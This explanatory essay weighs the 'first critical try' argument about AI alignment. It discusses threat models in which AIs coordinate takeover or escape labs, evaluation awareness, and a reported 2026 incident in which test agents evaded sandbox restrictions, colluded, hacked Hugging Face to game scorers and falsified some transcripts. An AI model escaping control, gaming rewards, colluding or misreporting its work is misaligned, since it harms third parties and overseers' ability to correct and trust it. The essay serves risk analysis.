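| **Unilateral** | One AI, counting its copies, could overpower everyone else | That AI tries to take over | Plausibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single AI |
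| **Coordination** | AIs that run cybersecurity, oversight and armies could take over together | They all try, and they coordinate | Harder, but limiting reliance on AIs and their ability to coordinate would help |
| **Short-term correlation** | A war breaks out and many AIs separately grab power within days | They all seek power in a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication isn't enough |
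| **Long-term correlation** | AIs escape from laboratories in different countries, months apart | They all seek power over a long period, and people fail to contain them | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to respond |

Carlsmith roughly counts a group of AIs as one agent if they share a history and want the same outcome for the world. Your clones would be separate agents if you were selfish, because each would look after itself, but if you were altruistic they would all be working for the same thing. The company in the invented example ran thousands of copies of its system. The copies had a unilateral DSA if they all wanted the same future, but they would have had to coordinate if each cared only about its own survival.

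The obvious way to keep every powerful AI in check is to use other powerful AIs. A company might need one superintelligent AI to protect its computers from another, and a third to supervise an assistant whose behaviour no human can follow. But if only Agents B, C and D can restrain Agent A, the four of them together might be able to defeat humanity.

To do so, they would need a way to coordinate, which they might lack if people monitored every channel between them. People could also rely partly on AI systems that aren't agents, on ordinary technology they can check for themselves, or on forms of defence that are much easier than attack. Carlsmith still thinks that if AI development continues unabated, some group of AIs will probably have a coordination DSA eventually. He thinks that research on how AIs coordinate is neglected, and that preventing coordination may be an important defence against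 AIs that are only somewhat superhuman.

Yudkowsky is much more pessimistic about using superintelligences to restrain each other. He expects them to negotiate an arrangement that suits all of them, and sees no reason why it would include sparing the Earth. He also argues that the plan doesn't remove the critical try, because everyone dies if it fails. He is right about that, but the plan could still improve the odds, which is all its proponents need to claim.

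AIs might seek power at about the same time without negotiating. Carlsmith thinks uncoordinated AIs are very unlikely to do this at exactly the same moment, but one commenter on his essay doubted this, because they could all be waiting for the same event. Carlsmith does see several ways it could happen over a period of days. A war or natural disaster might make success more likely for all of them at once. One AI might also make an open bid for power, and others might join in to get a share of what it gained, or because they expected to be worse off once people had caught the first.

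In his example of slower correlation, Agent A escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country. Agent B later does the same in another country, perhaps without knowing that Agent A exists. If this happened often enough, people could lose control even if the agents were fighting each other. A gap of six months would give people a better chance of dealing with Agent A before Agent B started than a gap of a few days. A long-term correlation DSA is therefore easier to prevent, but more worrying if AIs have one, because they could disempower everyone without acting at nearly the same time.

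A single bad AI can misuse a unilateral DSA, whereas the other kinds require a whole group of AIs to go wrong. The need for a group is some comfort, but perhaps less than it would be with people, because similarly trained AIs may share the same flaws. Carlsmith notes that nobody today could take over the world alone, but that some human groups may already be able to take over their own countries if all their members cooperate. He asks how much of our comfort about this comes from trusting their motives, and how much from other things that might not apply to AIs.

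Another commenter thought all this reasoning was premature. Someone told fifty years ago that everyone would carry an AI and depend on it to find the grocery store might have expected it to take over the world, the commenter argued, yet nobody worries about Siri coordinating to send us all the wrong way. Someone replied that Siri can't coordinate in any threatening way, but agreed that by the time AIs can, people may know enough about how they work not to worry. Under Carlsmith's categories, keeping each AI too weak to take over alone would still leave three other kinds of first critical try, though the categories don't predict whether people will know enough by then.

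### First try or last try?

One critic of the claim argues that people will have many tries at aligning general AI. Existing systems are already fairly general but too weak to take over, and each new one is only somewhat more capable than the last. People can learn from all of them. The critic says that if "first try" just means the last system people build before losing power, "last try" would be a better name.

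This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the first AGI must kill everyone. But the critic counts every general AI, while Yudkowsky counts only attempts at a dangerous level, so both could be right about the numbers. If a parachutist makes forty jumps from a practice tower before she jumps from an aeroplane, her first jump from an aeroplane is her forty-first overall. It will be her last if the parachute fails, but she will probably jump again if it opens, so "last try" would be a misleading name for a try that might succeed.

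The critic considers another interpretation, that people couldn't reverse the decision to deploy AI widely, and replies that the same is true of electricity and most other technologies. That is also correct, but an irretrievable failure is worse than an irreversible decision. Engineers can still replace a bad power station after electricity has been widely adopted.

The critic's last point is harder to dismiss. By the time someone builds an AI that can take over, earlier AIs will probably have done much of the research, so it may be unclear how far the attempt is "humanity's try". People might have to get one critical try right, and their AIs the next one.

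### A critical try for each generation

One commenter on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* expects this. He is almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and now runs the AI Futures Project. Other commenters call him Daniel, one mentions Daniel Kokotajlo's comments, and he describes the group's war games as an insider. He also imagined the space capsule that could detect when it was carrying astronauts.

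Kokotajlo expects an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AIs builds, tests and deploys the next while people matter less and less. If one generation is aligned but builds a misaligned successor, people are in trouble again. He doesn't expect this to go on forever, because some generation will eventually find an alignment method that works for all its successors. (He thinks the AIs will understand why it works, but that people probably won't.)

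He expects more than one critical try because AIs should be able to deceive a company well before they can find such a method. The first AIs that can scheme successfully will be in much the same position as today's researchers, who find it much easier to make the next model smarter than to make it reliably aligned.

Suppose each critical try has a one-in-three chance of failure. Kokotajlo thinks this might be about right for a single try if the only other problem were the usual optimism of people running a project. With two independent tries, the chance of failing at least one is 1 − (2/3)² = 5/9, or about 56 percent. So even if people would probably survive each try, they could still be more likely than not to die.

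For any number of tries, the formula is

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the chance of failing the first try, p₂ is the chance of failing the second after surviving the first, and so on. The formula is always correct if the probabilities are defined in this way, but people can't assume that p₂ is the same as p₁. Surviving the first try might tell them something about the second.

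For example, suppose there is a 50 percent chance that alignment is easy, in which case no try ever fails, and a 50 percent chance that it is hard, in which case each try has a 2/3 chance of failing. The first try then has a 1/3 chance of failing. If people survive it, they should become more confident that alignment is easy, and their estimate of the risk on the second try should fall to 1/6. The total risk over two tries is 1 − (2/3 × 5/6), or about 44 percent, compared with about 56 percent if the risk stayed at 1/3. With more tries, the difference gets much bigger.

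| Number of critical tries | Chance of at least one failure if tries are independent | Chance if all tries are easy or all are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 56% | 44% |
| 3 | 70% | 48% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% |

Success could also make the next try more dangerous. If a company became complacent after surviving the first try, and its chance of failing the second rose to one in two, the total risk would be about 67 percent.

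I expect the real tries to have a lot in common, since the same companies would be using similar methods and each aligned generation could help with the next. So the independent column probably exaggerates how fast the risk grows. But people can learn from a success only if it is real. A misaligned AI that is waiting for a better opportunity looks like an aligned AI, and people who mistook it for one would lower their estimate of the risk when they should raise it.

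### Does the series ever end?

Kokotajlo needs the series of tries to end, because a constant risk on every independent try would eventually kill everyone. Another commenter on *Irretrievability* worked out how fast the risk would have to fall if the tries never stopped. If the chance of failure is 1/2 on the first try, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, it falls too slowly. The chance of surviving *n* tries is then 1/(*n* + 1), which is 10 percent after nine tries and keeps falling towards zero.

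The commenter concluded that the risk on the *n*th try has to shrink faster than 1/*n*. That may not be enough, because the risks have to shrink fast enough to add up to a finite number. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, people have a 50 percent chance of surviving infinitely many tries.

Sam Marks, one of the researchers in the argument about misrepresentation, also expects a finite number of rounds, ending in either catastrophe or AIs that can properly handle whatever comes next. A commenter replied that AIs will by default keep improving for a long time, through many changes of design, with little human involvement. The commenter wrote that it is much easier for one AI to love us than for a competing swarm of loving AIs to build only loving successors forever.

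Yudkowsky seems to be closer to Kokotajlo and Marks on this. A commenter asked him whether it wouldn't be very different from having one shot if people aligned Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" but nobody could align the next AIs. Yudkowsky answered that France might have faced other wars later, but that didn't give it a second chance to get the Maginot Line right. He thinks an AI above some level could easily align its successor. The country of geniuses might fall short of that level, but he would count it as a victory if they could stabilise the world and were smart enough to notice that they couldn't align the next system.

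Yudkowsky can accept that there could be several critical tries, because "one try" means that nobody can repeat a failed try, however many different tries follow a successful one.

### Where does one try end and the next begin?

Many researchers hope to hand the alignment problem over to AIs. Ryan, the commenter who had defended Christiano and Marks, thought this made it harder to say which try is the critical one. He suggested it could be the whole project of handing over the problem, the first point when the AIs could take over if they all conspired, or the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build.

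Suppose a company's AIs start to replace its alignment researchers in March. By June there are enough of them, in the right positions, to seize power together, and in December they switch on a superintelligence they designed. The critical try could be the whole period from March to December, or it could begin in June, when the AIs have a decisive strategic advantage if they coordinate (a "coordination DSA"). Someone who chose December would have to explain why June was safe. Ryan thinks most of the problem is handing over to AIs that will do a good job, while avoiding a takeover before then.

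Another commenter thought "one shot" was a poor phrase because its accuracy depends on how people divide events into shots. The division shouldn't affect the total risk, though. If June and December each have an independent one-in-three chance of failure, the whole handover has a 56 percent chance of failure, and someone who calls it a single try should give that try a 56 percent risk. Dividing the handover into twenty tries doesn't make it more dangerous unless each try adds some risk of its own. Kokotajlo's argument avoids this mistake only if each generation brings new ways to fail.

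He gives some reasons to think it will. A new model usually differs from the last one in several ways. He says companies do some basic testing of many possible improvements, combine them, test the combination at a small scale, then scale it up and use the model internally to see what it can do. He notes that fairly minor changes to a rocket's design have caused major problems that nobody foresaw.

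### How first is first?

Kokotajlo also treats being first as a matter of degree. His scale runs from putting a rocket into orbit when nothing has ever left the atmosphere to sending astronauts to the International Space Station in a capsule identical to ten others that have already made the trip safely. The astronauts are different people, but that difference should not cause a crash. The eleventh trip is still critical for the people on board, even though very little about it is a first.

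Surviving a critical try doesn't necessarily make the next one familiar. The commenter who had suggested measuring a try against all the previous ones combined imagined a series of asteroids, any of which could wipe out humanity. People spot the first ten years ahead and deflect it with nuclear weapons. They spot a second, similar asteroid only six months ahead, so they have to act much faster. A third is so big that all the nuclear weapons in the world couldn't stop it. Each asteroid is a new problem, although people know more about asteroids every time.

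People facing a second critical try with AI would already have seen how at least one AI behaved when it could defeat humanity. This wouldn't prove much about a successor with a different design, and the earlier AI might still be waiting to act, but nobody could get this kind of evidence before the first try.

### Two remedies

Since a first critical try has to be both first and critical, Kokotajlo sees two ways to make one safer. People can make it less novel by rehearsing in very similar conditions, or make failure survivable.

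The huge, realistic tests he has in mind depend on being able to fool the AI. One commenter asked which techniques could do this, since they had seen none that work very well even on current models and thought the problem would only get worse as AIs improved. Another suggested looking for a rehearsal that people could stop partway through. If it were similar enough to the real thing, the eventual critical try wouldn't have to be a first. But this commenter acknowledged that one could argue anything people can still stop isn't similar enough.

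Kokotajlo suggests making failure survivable by using several layers of monitoring and backup, and by paying AIs so that they have less to gain by rebelling. He wants to prevent a sequence in which an AI pretends to be aligned, gives its successor the same values, and takes over the company and then the world. If people can interrupt this sequence at any stage, they can learn from the failure and try again. Carlsmith's proposal to keep every AI too weak to take over would work the same way, because an AI without a decisive strategic advantage can fail without killing everyone.

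Yudkowsky objects to treating such measures as if they removed the problem. He writes that wings keep an aeroplane up but don't make it weightless, so it will fall if they stop working. This is a good reason to keep checking the backups, but having them is still much safer than not having them.

A pessimist might also worry that extra layers of checks only postpone failure. The former aerospace engineer who estimated the odds of a Mars landing imagined the objection that a complicated system of checks could appear to work until an AI became clever enough to exploit it. By then AIs would be more powerful, so a failure that people could have survived earlier might be fatal.

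Realistic tests and backup layers could still reduce the risk substantially. Suppose the tests cut the chance of misalignment on each critical try from 1/3 to 1/6, and the backup layers stop half of the remaining failures from becoming irretrievable. The risk per try would fall to 1/12. Over two independent tries, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 − (11/12)², or about 16 percent, compared with 56 percent without either remedy. If the AIs that fool the tests also tend to fool the monitors, the backup layers will stop fewer than half of those failures, and the risk will be higher.

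Kokotajlo doesn't expect companies to do enough of this while they are racing each other. He doubts that any of them would pause for a year just before an intelligence explosion to make its AIs safer, though one might manage a month. He compares the race to driving across a city at an average of 80 miles an hour, where you might get through the first few blocks but will probably crash before you reach the other side.

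He puts the chance that the companies' current plans fail at 80 or 90 percent once he also accounts for the race, their secrecy and how little anyone understands about AI. His overall estimate of doom is lower because governments might agree on rules that make future tries less novel or their failures less deadly.

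## Does safe experience with capable AI count against the claim?

Millions of people use capable AI systems every day, and as far as anyone knows, none of those systems has tried to wipe them out. How reassuring this is depends on which claim is being tested. A single day alongside an AGI would disprove the claim that AGI kills everyone as soon as it exists. People disagree about whether today's systems count as AGIs. If they do, the claim is already false, and if they don't, it hasn't been tested.

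The first-critical-try claim instead implies that people should expect to survive until an AI is able to defeat humanity, even if every AI they build before then is badly misaligned. People who think alignment will succeed also expect to survive that period. Similarly, while a new bridge carries only bicycles, someone who thinks it will collapse under its first lorry and someone who thinks it will hold both expect the bicycles to get across.

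The bicycles could still reveal a problem, for instance if the bridge swayed. Some misaligned AIs might make a clumsy attempt to take over before they had any real chance, and the longer people go without seeing such an attempt, the less common AIs of that kind are likely to be. Years without an attempt would be stronger evidence once an AI could succeed, though an AI that was waiting for better odds wouldn't make an attempt either.

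### The charge of untestability

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nothing that happens before the disaster could count against the book's theory. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence, but they think a theory about the results of current training methods should also predict something about earlier AIs. If it makes predictions only about superintelligences, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

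Barnett and colleagues also think everyday experience counts against the claim. People use AIs in many situations that never came up in training, and developers keep giving them new tools, yet people "rarely, if ever, catch such AIs plotting to kill everyone". In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence about its aims, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that this reasoning could explain away any good behaviour. They give the example of a co-worker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The co-worker might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

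These two complaints don't fit together well, because the failure to find the plots the theory predicts can count against it only if it is testable. The three critics would probably answer that Yudkowsky and Soares keep changing what the theory predicts. They say the pair foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems act friendly, and then insisted that their theory had fitted the evidence all along. That is a reasonable complaint about the pair's track record and a reason to trust their confidence less. It is a weaker objection to item 3 of the 2022 list, which placed the danger at the level where an AI could kill everyone.

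The cookie example is also weaker than it looks. Office workers have always had the opportunity to poison each other and almost never do, which is excellent evidence that a co-worker's cookies are safe, but no AI has yet had the opportunity to take over the world.

S.K., a LessWrong user who annotated the essay line by line, similarly argues that no known model can take over or survive without people, so a model that somehow destroyed humanity today would gain nothing by it. An AI that doesn't believe it could escape or win may not try. On this view, both sides should expect to see no plots from current models.

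One commenter on the essay argued that part of the case for danger has to rest on logic. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers that current models can't carry out, that is already a reason to worry about later models that can. The commenter complained that when researchers produce such behaviour in an experiment, people dismiss it as artificial. This argument is a good defence of worrying, but it shows only that something could happen, while the book's title makes the stronger claim that it almost certainly will.

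### Predictions about the years before

Barnett had complained earlier that MIRI's researchers rarely make new predictions about what will happen before the disaster. Yudkowsky answers that the end of a process can be easier to predict than the middle. Barnett called this a cop-out. Others defended it with the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose moves people can't predict even though they can predict that it will beat them. Barnett replied that the example assumes too much, including that humanity and an AI would be playing a game that only one of them can win.

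Another commenter had a better test, which is that MIRI's theory ought to predict something in particular about the coming years, though nobody should expect it to predict everything. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will be next month, even without knowing its colour. Similarly, someone with a climate forecast for 2100 will have one for 2040 as well.

The claim does predict a few things. According to the later items in the 2022 list, patched problems may come back in more capable systems, and AIs will at some point start behaving better than their aims would justify. Researchers can look for both before any AI is able to win, though the predictions are hard to refute because they are vague about dates.

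The predictions also have to be ones that other people wouldn't have made. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected to giving Yudkowsky credit for foreseeing that AIs would find ways to score well without doing what their makers wanted. Researchers had seen this long before, as in a 1998 experiment that rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target. They forgot to penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles. Anyone who knew about such cases could have predicted more of them, whatever they thought about superintelligence.

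A defender of MIRI pointed out that if an optimist and a pessimist agree about everything up to the critical try, the optimist's theory is as untested as the pessimist's. The same defender thought MIRI had made plenty of testable predictions that distinguished its view from that of people who didn't expect AGI in their lifetimes, but none that distinguished it from that of people who expected AGI and thought it would go well. Someone else replied that the two sides aren't in quite the same position. If Jesus returned tomorrow, this would refute everyone who said he never would, but another ordinary day would refute nobody. An AI catastrophe that left no survivors would refute the optimists in the same way.

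The pessimists' theory isn't false just because it is hard to test. But as another commenter noted, that difficulty makes great confidence in the theory suspicious, including MIRI's estimate of more than 90 percent. Being sure that the risk is tiny is equally suspicious.

### Misbehaviour by weak systems

Not all experience with AI has been reassuring. In the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of chatbots behaving badly. In one, Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler". They say these cases are what you'd expect if AIs have alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that the behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien, since Hitler was a real person. One badly written instruction apparently turned Grok into MechaHitler, and S.K. thinks it wouldn't have done that to a person.

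A commenter in another discussion asked why people look only at the well-behaved models. The commenter wrote that if Grok had been powerful enough for its misbehaviour to kill people, everyone would already be dead. On this view, people survived and Grok's makers were able to fix it because it was weak.

The comment usefully corrects the argument from everyday safety, because a failure rate that is tolerable in a chatbot might be disastrous in a stronger system. But it assumes that a more powerful Grok would have done something lethal. Grok's weakness is only part of the reason nobody died, because a system can post vile things in the voice of a made-up character without having a plan, and a much more capable system could still do nothing worse than that.

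Still, bad behaviour can be stronger evidence than good behaviour. Suppose a test catches 10 percent of misaligned AIs and wrongly flags 1 percent of aligned ones, and you start with a 50 percent estimate that an AI is misaligned. Failing the test would raise that estimate to about 91 percent, while passing would lower it only to about 48 percent. Ten independent passes would lower it to about 28 percent. The passes must be independent because an AI that passes every test for the same reason, such as detecting that it is being tested, has in effect passed only one.

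### Does alignment hold as capability rises?

Yudkowsky's critics would have a much stronger case if AIs became better aligned as they became more capable. Barnett and colleagues think this is already happening. They say OpenAI's models became much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released each one, saw what went wrong and patched it. They expect this to continue while AIs are about as hard to control as Microsoft, which nobody can simply switch off but which can't take over the world.

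They also repeat Collier's inference that gradual progress gives people more than one chance. In their example, people use genetic engineering to breed cleverer and cleverer humans, and have many generations to notice problems. But there would still be a first generation able to defeat everyone else.

The record from GPT-1 to GPT-5 is better evidence than this argument. If models kept becoming more obedient over many more generations, people would have good reason to lower their estimate of the risk at the next step. But GPT-1 could barely follow an instruction, so part of the improvement in obedience is an improvement in ability. The cases that matter are those in which a model understands what people want but does something else. It would be even more informative if developers correctly predicted how the next model would misbehave, because they will have to rely on such predictions at the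 critical try.

### Do AIs behave the same when they recognise a test?

All of this evidence is less useful if AIs act differently when they think someone is testing them, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), which introduces a way to measure evaluation awareness, describes how it can mislead people in either direction. A model might behave well because it knows it is in a test, leading people to underestimate the danger. Or it might behave badly because it has noticed that nothing in the simulation is real, leading people to overestimate the danger. The second possibility would weaken arguments that rely on alarming laboratory experiments.

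*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the problem appears to grow with model size. All the models it studied distinguish internally between being tested and being used, in at least some layers of the network. The paper also describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment. The model had said so frequently that it might be in a test that the evaluator didn't consider the results reliable. The problem would have been harder to detect if the model had drawn the same conclusion without saying so.

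Most people who ask a chatbot for help aren't testing it, so everyday use partly avoids this difficulty, and the argument from everyday safety is stronger than it first seems. But if an AI behaves the same way in tests and in ordinary use, that shows only that being tested doesn't change its behavior, not what it would do with a real chance to take over, since neither situation offers one.

It would count heavily against the pessimists if researchers falsely convinced a very capable AI that it could take over, confirmed by reading its internal workings that it believed them, and found that it still left people in charge. If several generations of AIs passed this test, it would be much harder to argue that the next one would fail. If an AI tried to take over, that would be bad news, but people would survive and could learn from it.

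### The Hugging Face break-in

Researchers got a real failure to study in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), models that should have had no internet access got around their restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release and was running with reduced safeguards.

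Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated independently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents (running copies of a model, each working on a task) found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators warn that their data missed some of the activity, and that they had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable.

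The agents attacked another company just to get passing scores, many of them on tasks that were impossible. OpenAI says they were mainly looking for solutions to copy, while METR thinks they were mostly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Most already had the answer they needed but believed the scorer would also check how they had got it. It didn't, so the attack was unnecessary. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, though some refused.

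OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. In early July the agents caused an outage. OpenAI's security team closed off one of their routes and rebuilt the affected service, which accidentally erased their messages, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents were communicating again. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate properly, and the next day it connected the breach to its agents.

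OpenAI then locked away the research model and paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company had improved the monitor using what it learned from this incident, so this doesn't show how well it would catch a different kind of misbehaviour.

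In September a configuration error gave another research model limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company used teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they found several new ways out, which it closed. That same month METR and Redwood said that a review earlier in the year had also found new weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

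California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which doesn't mean there were 80 successful attacks. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, he also alleges that OpenAI detected the September escape within minutes but let the training run continue for another two hours. No court has yet tested the allegations.

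### What a non-critical failure can show

OpenAI and METR were trying to explain what had gone wrong, so any lesson for the argument about critical tries is an inference. In the break-in, hundreds of agents worked together against their makers' wishes. This was plainly a non-critical failure, because people afterwards switched the agents off, read their messages and changed the training.

Someone on Yudkowsky's side could point to the first week of July, when OpenAI found a problem, applied a fix and resumed testing, and the problem came back almost at once. This is a small example of what item 12 warns about. OpenAI also took almost eight weeks to get from the first unauthorised internet access to a serious investigation, which would be too slow against an AI that could win in less time. The evidence wasn't entirely trustworthy either, since METR found that agents had falsified small parts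 of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

Barnett and his co-authors could point out that they had named cheating for rewards as one of the most plausible future risks because existing systems already did it. The agents wanted a better test score, and nothing in the two reports suggests that they wanted to kill anyone. If the allegations about September are accurate, OpenAI also learned from failure as it should, going from missing an escape for weeks to detecting one in minutes.

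Both readings are reasonable, because the incident bears on how well people prepare, not on how many tries they will get. The incident weakens any claim that AIs will stay within their permissions just because they have been pleasant to talk to, and any claim that developers can't learn from failures. The 11 days in September fit Kokotajlo's guess that a company in a race might pause for a month but not for a year.

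People have already drawn different conclusions from the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and only later as one of misalignment. California Attorney General Rob Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI as "science fiction fantasies" and blames a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. These explanations are compatible, since a careless company is more likely to let a misaligned system loose.

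Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said in November that he still considers the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI "close to zero". Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is his personal judgement and that the investigation did not measure this risk. His company's survival is consistent with his estimate, but also with MIRI's, because the agents that attacked it had no chance of defeating humanity.
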